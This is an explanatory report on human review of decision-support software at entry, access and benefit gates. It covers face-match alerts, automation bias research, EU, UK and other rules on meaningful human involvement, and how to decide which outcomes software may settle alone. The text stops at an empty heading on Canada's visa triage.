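# Human oversight of AI decision support at the gate: entry, access and eligibility decisions

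## Gatekeeping decisions, and why a person is put in them

A gatekeeping decision is a decision to grant or refuse a person access to a place, a territory or a benefit. Border officers, shop guards, stadium stewards and benefit caseworkers make such decisions, and many now use a decision support system, which is software that produces a match, flag, score or recommendation for a person to weigh before deciding. That person is the reviewer, who checks the output and can accept or reject it. The provider supplies the software, and the deployer uses it on people. Deployers rely on the reviewer to notice a wrong output before it leads to a wrongful refusal, which means refusing or removing someone who was entitled to enter or to receive the benefit. Anyone who sets up or judges such a check needs to know how often reviewers catch wrong outputs and what helps them do so.

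Suppose a shop has barred a man for stealing. The manager saves a still from the security camera and adds it to the watchlist, the set of people the system looks for. A month later a different man, who has never been in the shop, walks in. A camera above the door captures his face, and the software compares it with every picture on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number that is higher the more alike the faces are, as the Metropolitan Police explain in their policy on searching stored images. The deployer has chosen a match threshold, the score above which the system treats two faces as the same person. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, the procedure for live face-recognition cameras in UK immigration policing, requires a threshold above 0.64. The man's score is above the shop's own threshold, so the guard's phone shows an alert, an output that prompts a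 reviewer to act on a person or a bag.

The guard now compares two pictures, as police officers do in the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Immigration officers call this step adjudication, and under Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* they must consider the person, the system and the surroundings. According to a document on the UK Parliament website, police officers decide after an alert whether it is reasonable, whether to engage with the person, and what action to take. Separating these judgments matters at a shop door, because a guard who wrongly believes the match does much less damage by only asking the man his name than by walking him out in front of other customers.

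If the guard walks him out, the man must seek a remedy afterwards by learning why it happened, finding someone who will review the decision, and showing that he is not the person in the photograph. Unless someone also changes the watchlist or the threshold, he will probably set off the same alert next week, because the picture on file still resembles him.

A benefit office follows a similar process. A form replaces the camera image, tax and employment records replace the watchlist, and a claim that scores above some cut-off goes to a caseworker, who may stop the payment. If that happens, the claimant can appeal.

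### Four tasks for the software

Software at a gate does one of four jobs. One-to-one comparison checks a traveller's face against the photograph in a single document. One-to-many search checks a face against a whole list, so each added entry increases the chance of an accidental resemblance. Live systems raise an alert when the similarity score reaches a threshold, while the Metropolitan Police's system for stored images ranks potential matches and a trained user decides whether any is viable. Detection software marks the part of an X-ray or body scan where a weapon or other prohibited object may be. Scoring software puts an applicant on a scale or in a category. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a system that Poland's employment services used between 2014 and 2019. The system sorted jobseekers into three categories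 using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support they received.

Scoring is harder to review than the other tasks. A reviewer can often find out whether the machine was right by comparing two faces or opening a bag, but can't determine a jobseeker's correct category just by looking at the person.

Face comparison can produce a false match, which treats two different people as the same, or a false non-match, which fails to recognise that two images show the same person. Which error harms an innocent person depends on the task. A false non-match harms the rightful holder of a passport, while a false match harms the stranger in the shop. Reviewers tend to see only the errors that stop the process.

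| Task | Error that reaches a reviewer | Error that tends to pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Face against one document | False non-match: the gate holds back the rightful holder | False match: an impostor goes through |
| Face against a list | False match: a stranger sets off an alert | False non-match: a listed person walks in |
| Object in a bag or on a body | False alarm on a harmless item | Missed item, unless the reviewer also searches unmarked images |
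| Scoring an applicant | Wrong score that sends the case to a caseworker | Wrong score that the office acts on automatically |

Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The practical effect of a given error rate depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present, which is very low at most gates. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British group that campaigns against the technology, put the number of people scanned by police cameras in London over a year at more than 3 million. According to the force's figures in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people after live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, or fewer than one for every 3,000 people scanned.

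When prevalence is this low, even rare false matches can outnumber the true ones. If five of 10,000 visitors are on the watchlist and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the rest, about ten unlisted people will set off an alert, compared with at most five listed ones. The London force reports a much better record, with ten false alerts in the year, eight of them for Black people, and no arrests from any of them. In four of the ten cases officers did not stop the person, but the count does not show whether they rejected the alert or lost the person in the crowd, so it is weak evidence of how well the human check works. Having few false alerts also has a drawback, because officers get little practice at rejecting wrong alerts when nearly all of them are right.

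### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an output, or to stop looking for evidence against it, because it came from a machine. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as the guard did with the stranger. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a baggage screener passes a knife that is visible in the image but has no box around it.

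The concern goes back to industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who automate a plant leave its staff with whatever the designers could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their skills also fade with disuse, so they are out of practice when the machine fails. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the person does.

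Her argument applies fully to an officer watching a row of passport gates that open correctly all morning, but it is weaker where the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked, such as the man himself and his driving licence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in an experiment they published in 1999. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator, half with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events and half with the instruments alone. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail but the instruments could not. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, shows that aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these six events and unaided students 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these figures as 41 and 3 per cent. On six other events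 the aid gave a wrong prompt that the instruments contradicted, and aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or about 65 per cent of the time.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid helped on the events it got right. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it gave notice of about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94, but their doubts did not protect them from following it. The participants were students at a simulator, not border officers, but professional pilots fared no better in a related trial that Aviation Today described. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine on a false fire warning, although they wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

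Not every mistaken acceptance counts as automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available, and errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the term. On this account, a guard who makes a mistake with a blurred picture and four seconds to decide has not shown automation bias, because the deployer gave the guard nothing to check with. Jovchevski and colleagues also note the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err reject its advice even where it outperforms them.

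### What the reviewer is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can have in an automated decision, including a "warm body" role that merely protects a job. Four reasons for having a reviewer matter most at a gate: to catch errors, to fit the rule to the individual, to show respect for the person refused, and to have someone who answers for the decision.

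Catching errors is the most obvious of these, and Michigan is the usual cautionary example. The state's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored, and, if no reply came, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were wrong. The two sets of cases may not have been alike, so human review may not explain the whole difference, and a check that leaves nearly half the accusations false is a poor one. Adding a person also does not reliably improve on the machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone.

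Fitting the rule to the individual is a separate job, because here the system's output may be correct. A face-matching system may correctly identify a barred man at the door, but he has come for his child's medicine and the pharmacy counter is inside. More accurate matching would not help him. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses the term individual justice for the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. But individual justice has to coexist with consistency. Binns warns that uneven use of human judgment can itself create inequities. One guard might let the man in, for example, while the guard on the next shift turns him away.

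The argument from respect has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, refusal by a machine reduces a person to a data record, and a human decision-maker corrects this simply by being human. In the weak version, which Crootof and colleagues find perhaps more palatable, the human matters for what he or she does, such as considering context or letting the refused person contest the decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that European data protection law has embraced a right to a human decision but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

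Making a person responsible for the decision gives the refused person, or a court, somebody to hold to account. Crootof and colleagues accept this where the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who lacks these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result he or she could not affect.

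A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Trained face examiners in a back office, with good images and plenty of time, may catch more false matches, but the man at the door never speaks to anyone who can decide. A courteous guard who has no power to override (to depart from the machine's output) can listen to him but can't correct the error. Crootof and colleagues argue that the powers a person needs depend on the purpose. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, a person needs insight into how the machine reached it but no power to alter it, and to take the blame a person may need only to be present.

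In the Polish jobseeker system, client advisers could override the category the system assigned, and a person was formally accountable for every classification. But the advisers had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The EDPS judged that the advisers could not meaningfully intervene in practice.

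### In, on and over the loop

Policy writers usually describe the reviewer's position with the metaphor of a loop. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, while one "on the loop" watches and can intervene. "Over the loop" is used more loosely for someone who sets the rules and reviews results without following single cases. Wilson and colleagues trace the metaphor to engineering diagrams of remotely supervised machines, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can join the circuit. They argue that a decision system has no such return path and that the metaphor obscures what the person does.

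Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role by whether the process would produce a decision if that person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a necessary step and the role is "constitutive", as when a refusal takes effect only after the reviewer approves it. If it would, but the person could still stop or change the result, the role is "corrective", as when a refusal takes effect unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds. The reviewer's screen might look the same in both cases, but when the reviewer is distracted, refusals take effect only under the veto rule.

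One gate can contain both arrangements. At an airport gate that opens on a face match, the officer on watch has a corrective role, because travellers go through unless the officer steps in. Travellers whom the gate rejects go to a desk, where the officer is a necessary step if only an officer can refuse entry. In such cases, Baum and Laux apply the test to each decision process separately.

A reviewer who must click "approve" on every case and does so without looking is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight. For them, an overseer is someone who is prepared and in a position to intervene to reduce the risks substantially, and a well-run corrective arrangement may protect people better than perfunctory approval. The EDPS similarly concludes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should supervise the system as if it operated autonomously.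 Both approval and corrective arrangements need meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result.

People can also do corrective work before or after a decision. Someone who reads the week's log can have the threshold changed for the following week, and someone can set limits in advance, such as no refusal on a face match alone. Neither can intervene for a visitor who is at the door now. These two roles are the closest equivalents in Baum and Laux's scheme to a person "over the loop", though they do not use that expression.

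At a small site, one guard may have to confirm each alert and also be the only person who can notice when the system is going wrong. Baum and Laux warn that taking part in the process can compromise the critical distance that supervision requires. Where a second person at the door is not feasible, they suggest that an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation review decisions in aggregate. Someone reading a month of alerts together can see that the same photograph keeps producing false matches, a pattern that is hard for a guard to see when judging one person at a time.

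## Establishing what the law requires of the reviewer

Two EU laws cover the reviewer's role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a deployer has to know whether its reviewer does enough for a decision to count as human. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists what a reviewer must be able to do. As of December 2026, only the GDPR's rules on review are in force, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by more than a year.

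### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU treats this as a prohibition, so a person does not have to invoke it. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A deployer relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If the decision is based on sensitive data, which includes face data processed to identify someone, it may be fully automated only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

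Refusing a visa or stopping a benefit clearly has legal effects. Removing someone from a shop is harder to classify. The effect may be too slight for Article 22 if they can buy the same goods across the road, but the argument for applying it is stronger if the shop contains the only pharmacy they can reach.

A deployer cannot avoid the article by having someone relay the machine's result. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities required the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

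The Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender that received the score refused the loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

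A company that scores visa applicants for a ministry could be in the same position if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The case also involved two separate organisations, so it is arguable how far the ruling applies to an office that both scores and decides. Override records are the obvious evidence of how much caseworkers rely on the score. An office whose caseworkers depart from the score once in 500 cases will find it hard to show that they make the decisions themselves, unless it can also show that the score is nearly always right.

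*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what a refused person is entitled to learn. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling also matters for the design of the review, because a caseworker who cannot get such an account from the provider has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

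Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new wording that would set out when automated decisions are allowed and let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, and the existing wording stands unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

### Which gates the AI Act covers

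The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Most high-risk gatekeeping systems fall under Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 and left the human oversight duties unchanged. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

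The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A deployer who relies on one of the draft's examples should therefore check whether it is still in the final text.

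Annex III covers "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It does not cover one-to-one verification, so an airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is not high-risk on this ground. If the gate also checked the face against a criminal database, the European Commission would class it as remote identification.

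The harder cases depend on whether people are actively involved. In the Commission's view, telling them about the camera is not enough. They must take part, for example by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor. The draft treats surveillance cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station as remote, but not a scanner at a fenced event area that checks visitors against a terrorism watchlist while they stand in a marked zone and face it. A camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned supporters is also not remote under the draft, because people have to step in front of it to get in.

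If the shop in the earlier example has a camera above the door that captures everyone who walks past, the system resembles the metro camera, and the shop would face the high-risk duties. If the owner installed a barrier and a marked spot where each customer had to look into the lens, the system would resemble the stadium's, and those duties might not apply. Yet the software, the watchlist and the chance of a false match might be the same in both cases, and so would the harm to a stranger whom the guard turned away. The distinction is therefore a weak guide to risk, and it is one of the examples most worth checking in the final guidelines.

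Software that only detects suspicious objects at a station or airport does not use biometric data, so it falls outside the biometric part of the list. A baggage screener's duties come mainly from aviation security law.

**Benefits.** Annex III covers systems used by or on behalf of public authorities to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission includes software that only flags a claim for a caseworker to investigate, because a flag can delay or suspend payment before anyone has judged the claim. The Commission also lists employment and training services as essential, so a new system that sorted jobseekers into categories, as the Polish one did, would probably be high-risk too.

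**Borders and visas.** The list covers lie-detection tools, risk scores for people who want to enter, software that helps officials examine visa, residence and asylum applications, and systems that detect or identify people for border control. It excludes the verification of travel documents at the border, but the Commission treats the same check as high-risk when it is part of deciding a visa application, because it helps the official judge the evidence. A score used only to send a traveller to a second desk is also covered, even though an officer there makes the decision.

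Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's draft classifies systems only by their intended purpose and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. A reviewer's role can count only as evidence that the software does a minor job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which can exempt it from the high-risk class. A tool that translates an application or a chatbot that looks up the applicant's age can qualify for this exemption, but a chatbot that gives a caseworker legal answers tailored to the case cannot. Software that uses personal data to evaluate people (profiling) never qualifies.

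A visa risk score stays high-risk however much authority the officer has. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes the Commission's draft to mean that a system stays in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot overturn the result. The Commission's general passage on human involvement does not support the inference that a person who can overturn the result takes the system out of that class. An arrangement in which the reviewer cannot overturn the result will, however, fail the oversight duties once they apply.

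Some deployers have more time to comply. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Commission's draft, written before the postponement took effect, gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, so owners of older systems will need to check the date in the amended Act. AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they were in place before August 2027.

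### What Article 14 asks for, item by item

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

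Point (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A guard at a shop door would need to know, for example, that poor light produces more doubtful matches. Monitoring also requires looking at many alerts together, so the guard or a colleague needs access to past ones.

Under point (b), reviewers need only be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on the output. The students in Skitka's flight simulator experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong prompts. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording of point (b), but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to change what reviewers do.

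Under point (c), reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly. Someone reviewing a face match must first know that a similarity score of 0.70 is not a 70 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person, because that chance also depends on how common true matches are. A caseworker in a benefit office needs to know which facts affected the score and whether any are out of date.

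Point (d) requires that reviewers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An override button would not be enough if managers discouraged reviewers from using it, as some did in the Polish jobseeker system.

Point (e) is the ability to intervene or to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. The safe state depends on the gate. At a row of passport gates, it probably means closing the lanes and sending travellers to officers, since leaving every gate open would let impostors through. For a system that stops benefit payments, it would be safer for claimants if payments continued until a caseworker had looked at the file.

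### What the deployer has to provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text that the 2026 amendment did not change that sentence. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has specified.

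Neither article mentions time. A deployer could train its guards well, give them authority to reject alerts and then send them so many that they have only four seconds for each. "Support" can reasonably be read to cover staffing and workload, and oversight under those conditions would hardly be effective, but a regulator would have to argue this from general wording. Deployers would do better to set a minimum review time or a maximum number of alerts in their own procedures.

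Several other duties in Article 26 affect the reviewer's work:

- Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. At a shop this would include the pictures that staff add to the watchlist.
- The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.
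- Public authorities must not use a system that is missing from the EU database in which the Act requires it to be registered.
- The deployer must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, with separate rules for police use.

Article 26 has special rules for police who use an AI system to search recorded images for a suspect. They need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need it when they are first trying to identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts. They may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

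### Two people for a remote match

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification that applies to no other high-risk system. The deployer may take "no action or decision" on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The wording covers more than refusal. A guard who approaches a customer because the system has identified him is arguably already acting on the identification, so both checks would have to come before the first question. The word "separately" also suggests that each person must compare the pictures, so a supervisor who countersigns the guard's conclusion without looking at the pictures would not be following the rule.

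A shop with one guard can still comply. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows the two people to come from different organisations and to include the person operating the system. The guard could therefore be one of them and someone at a monitoring centre the other. Even then, whether the second reviewer catches many of the errors that the first one misses depends on how the deployer arranges the two checks.

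The rule that two people must confirm a match has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force or border agency needs a legal basis to use this exception. From December 2027, a supermarket in the EU may need two people to confirm a match before its guard speaks to a suspected shoplifter, while a border agency with a legal exemption may need only one before an officer takes a traveller aside. The need for speed at a busy crossing is a fair argument for the exception, but a traveller has more to lose from a wrong match than a shopper does.

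The Act also bans police from using live remote face identification in publicly accessible places, with narrow exceptions. The European Commission does not regard airport passport control areas as publicly accessible, so the ban does not apply there, although such identification will usually be high-risk.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

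For ordinary personal data, the reform is more permissive than the EU rule. An organisation may generally let software take a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions based even partly on sensitive data. These limits matter most at physical gates, because face data used to identify someone are sensitive. They also apply to disability claims that rely on health records. To let software take such a decision alone, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Otherwise, a reviewer must be meaningfully involved. Police forces are subject to parallel provisions elsewhere in UK data protection law.

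In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to take an active part, to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it against all the available data and additional factors. They should not routinely apply the system's recommendations. The regulator wrote this guidance under the old Article 22, but the new statutory wording adopts the same idea. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so deployers should watch for them.

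On this reading, a guard who glances at a blurred picture and walks a man out has probably not been meaningfully involved, even though nobody else was there to decide. If the man's removal was significant enough for the rules to apply, the shop would then have made an automated decision using sensitive data.

### Canada, the United States, New Zealand and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision in every case.

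US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and allows waivers. It does not bind private shops or venues.

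New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code has applied to new uses since November 2025 and to existing ones since August 2026. Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must establish that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and it must adopt reasonable safeguards. One such safeguard is having staff check a match before acting on it. Unlike Article 14, the code doesn't list the abilities a reviewer must have, so a shop has to justify its arrangement in light of the risk.

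In Australia, the leading case concerns Bunnings, a hardware chain that scanned the faces of people entering dozens of its stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk. The Privacy Commissioner found in 2024 that the chain had broken the law. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed that finding. It accepted that Bunnings could collect the face data without consent to combat serious retail crime and protect people in its stores, but upheld the findings against the chain over what it told customers and how it governed the system. The dispute was mainly about collection and notice, so other retailers should not treat the ruling as approval of a particular way of checking matches.

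From 10 December 2026, Australian law will also require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, including those a person makes after software has done something substantially and directly related to the decision. This duty to disclose gives the reviewer no additional powers.

### Presence or effective oversight

These laws differ on whether a person must make the decision or must be able to oversee the system effectively. Canada's rule for higher-impact decisions is close to the first approach, and Article 14 of the AI Act is the clearest example of the second.

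A rule that only requires a human to take part in the decision lets an inspector see from the record who decided, and it gives a refused person somebody to ask. But an employee can satisfy the rule by approving every output without reading it. In Michigan, many of the fraud allegations were wrong even where a human reviewer had taken part.

Effective oversight is the better aim, but it is much harder to check. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that Article 14 requires an ability to override, which is invisible in the output and fades when the system works well. A regulator can confirm that the deployer assigned someone and held a training course, but he calls this a poor proxy. He cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure cannot be applied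 to guards or caseworkers, but the trial shows that trained professionals can still rely too much on the machine. Practitioners interviewed for the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also warned against treating oversight as a catchall. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can even lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

Requiring effective oversight will protect people better only if someone measures whether the oversight works. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch, and without one an inspector may end up checking little more than whether a reviewer was present and the paperwork was in order. A deployer can measure how well oversight works by recording overrides and by using seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among the reviewer's real cases. For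 now, the law in most of these places lets the deployer decide whether to do so.

| Decision | Regime | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a visa or benefit with the help of a score, EU | GDPR Article 22 now; AI Act from 2 December 2027 | Weigh the case and change the result; from 2027, also understand, interpret, override and stop the system |
| Removing someone from a shop after a remote face match, EU | GDPR Article 22 if the effect is significant; AI Act from 2 December 2027 | Reject the match; from 2027, two people must separately confirm it before anyone acts |
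| Acting on a remote face match at a border, EU | Data protection law now; AI Act from 2 December 2027 | As for the shop, but one person may be enough where the law so provides |
| Checking a face against a passport, EU | GDPR; outside the AI Act's high-risk list | Change the result before a significant refusal, unless an exception in Article 22 applies |
| Checking visitors who step up to a stadium camera, EU | GDPR; outside remote identification in the Commission's draft | Reject the match if refusal is significant; no two-person rule |
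| Significant decision using face or health data, UK | Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 | Take an active part, weigh all the evidence and go against the output, unless the law allows a fully automated decision |
| Federal decision at the two higher impact levels, Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Make the final decision |
| High-impact federal use, US | Memorandum M-25-21 | Oversee and intervene, with training suited to the system |
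| Face matching by a shop, New Zealand | Biometric Processing Privacy Code | No fixed list; checking matches can be a required safeguard |
| Face matching by a shop, Australia | Privacy Act | No general standard for the reviewer; duties concern collection, notice and governance |

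## Deciding which decisions the machine may make alone

Article 22 and the AI Act rule out some arrangements, but a border agency or benefit office still has to choose which outcomes the software may produce alone, which need a person, and whether to use the software at all. It has to decide this separately for each outcome, because one system usually produces several. A passport gate, for instance, can open or stay shut.

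### A test for each outcome

Whether a machine may decide alone should depend first on how much harm a mistake or delay would do, and to whom. A traveller who waits twenty minutes at a desk has lost little, but a claimant who waits three weeks for a first payment may have no money for food. The answer should also depend on whether a later correction would put the person back where they were. A benefit office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that happened because the claimant couldn't pay rent.

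Whether a machine may decide alone also depends on how much judgement the rule requires. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Standard* for welfare separates decisions that require judgement from those that do not. The ministry lets software renew a jobseeker's benefit when the person meets all the criteria and there are no issues. Canada's rule for visitors requires more judgement, because an officer must be satisfied that the applicant will leave at the end of the stay. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit post about a man who declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The officer refused him a transit visa because his finances were insufficient for the trip. Software can estimate from past files how officers would decide such a case, but that does not show whether this man would have caught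 his next flight.

The last consideration is whether the reviewer has any evidence that the machine lacked. A shop guard can ask for a driving licence, and a visa officer can telephone an employer. A caseworker who sees only a score and the data behind it has little to add, so sending them the case mostly causes delay. The deployer can change this by giving the caseworker access to documents and time to call the claimant.

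The machine can decide an outcome alone when the rule is mechanical, the data are reliable and a mistake is easy to undo. A person should be involved when a mistake would be serious and a reviewer can find out whether the machine was right. If a mistake would be serious and nobody can check the output, the deployer should not use the system for that outcome, because a reviewer could only approve the result without knowing whether it was right.

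Human review is a poor remedy for bias in an automated system because caseworkers can't detect bias from single claims. Some deployers still rely on it, including the Ministry of Social Development, which requires substantial human involvement wherever its staff cannot remove or sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process. Correcting or withdrawing the model would protect claimants better.

A deployer also cannot assume that software will pass hard cases to a person. The EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers have given it an explicit rule for handing cases over. In a benefit office, such a rule could send a claim to a caseworker whenever income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

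| Outcome | Cost of a mistake | Judgement needed | What the reviewer can add | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a passport gate | An impostor enters, which is hard to undo | Little | Nothing, unless an officer also looks | Machine, with a strict threshold |
| Refusing a traveller entry | Serious, sometimes irreversible | Much | Questions, other documents, other records | Officer |
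| Removing a shopper after a face match | Humiliation, perhaps no access to medicine | Some | The man himself and his identity card | Guard |
| Renewing a benefit when all criteria are met | An overpayment, usually recoverable | Little | Little | Machine |
| Stopping a benefit because of a fraud score | Unpaid rent, possibly eviction | Much | Documents and the claimant's account | Caseworker, with payments continuing meanwhile |

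### Passport gates

One rule lets the machine admit or approve people but allows only a person to refuse them. Passport gates follow this rule when they open on a face match and send everyone else to an officer.

Suppose 10,000 people go through the gates in a day, and three of them use someone else's passport. If the gates reject 2 per cent of rightful holders and two of the three impostors, the officers see about 200 rightful holders and two impostors. An officer who treats every rejected traveller as a suspect will be wrong about 99 times in 100, but one who assumes the gate has made another mistake may let an impostor through.

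The third impostor has already entered the country without any officer looking at him, because only rejected travellers go to the desk. An agency that uses this arrangement relies almost entirely on the threshold to keep impostors out.

### Canada's visa triage

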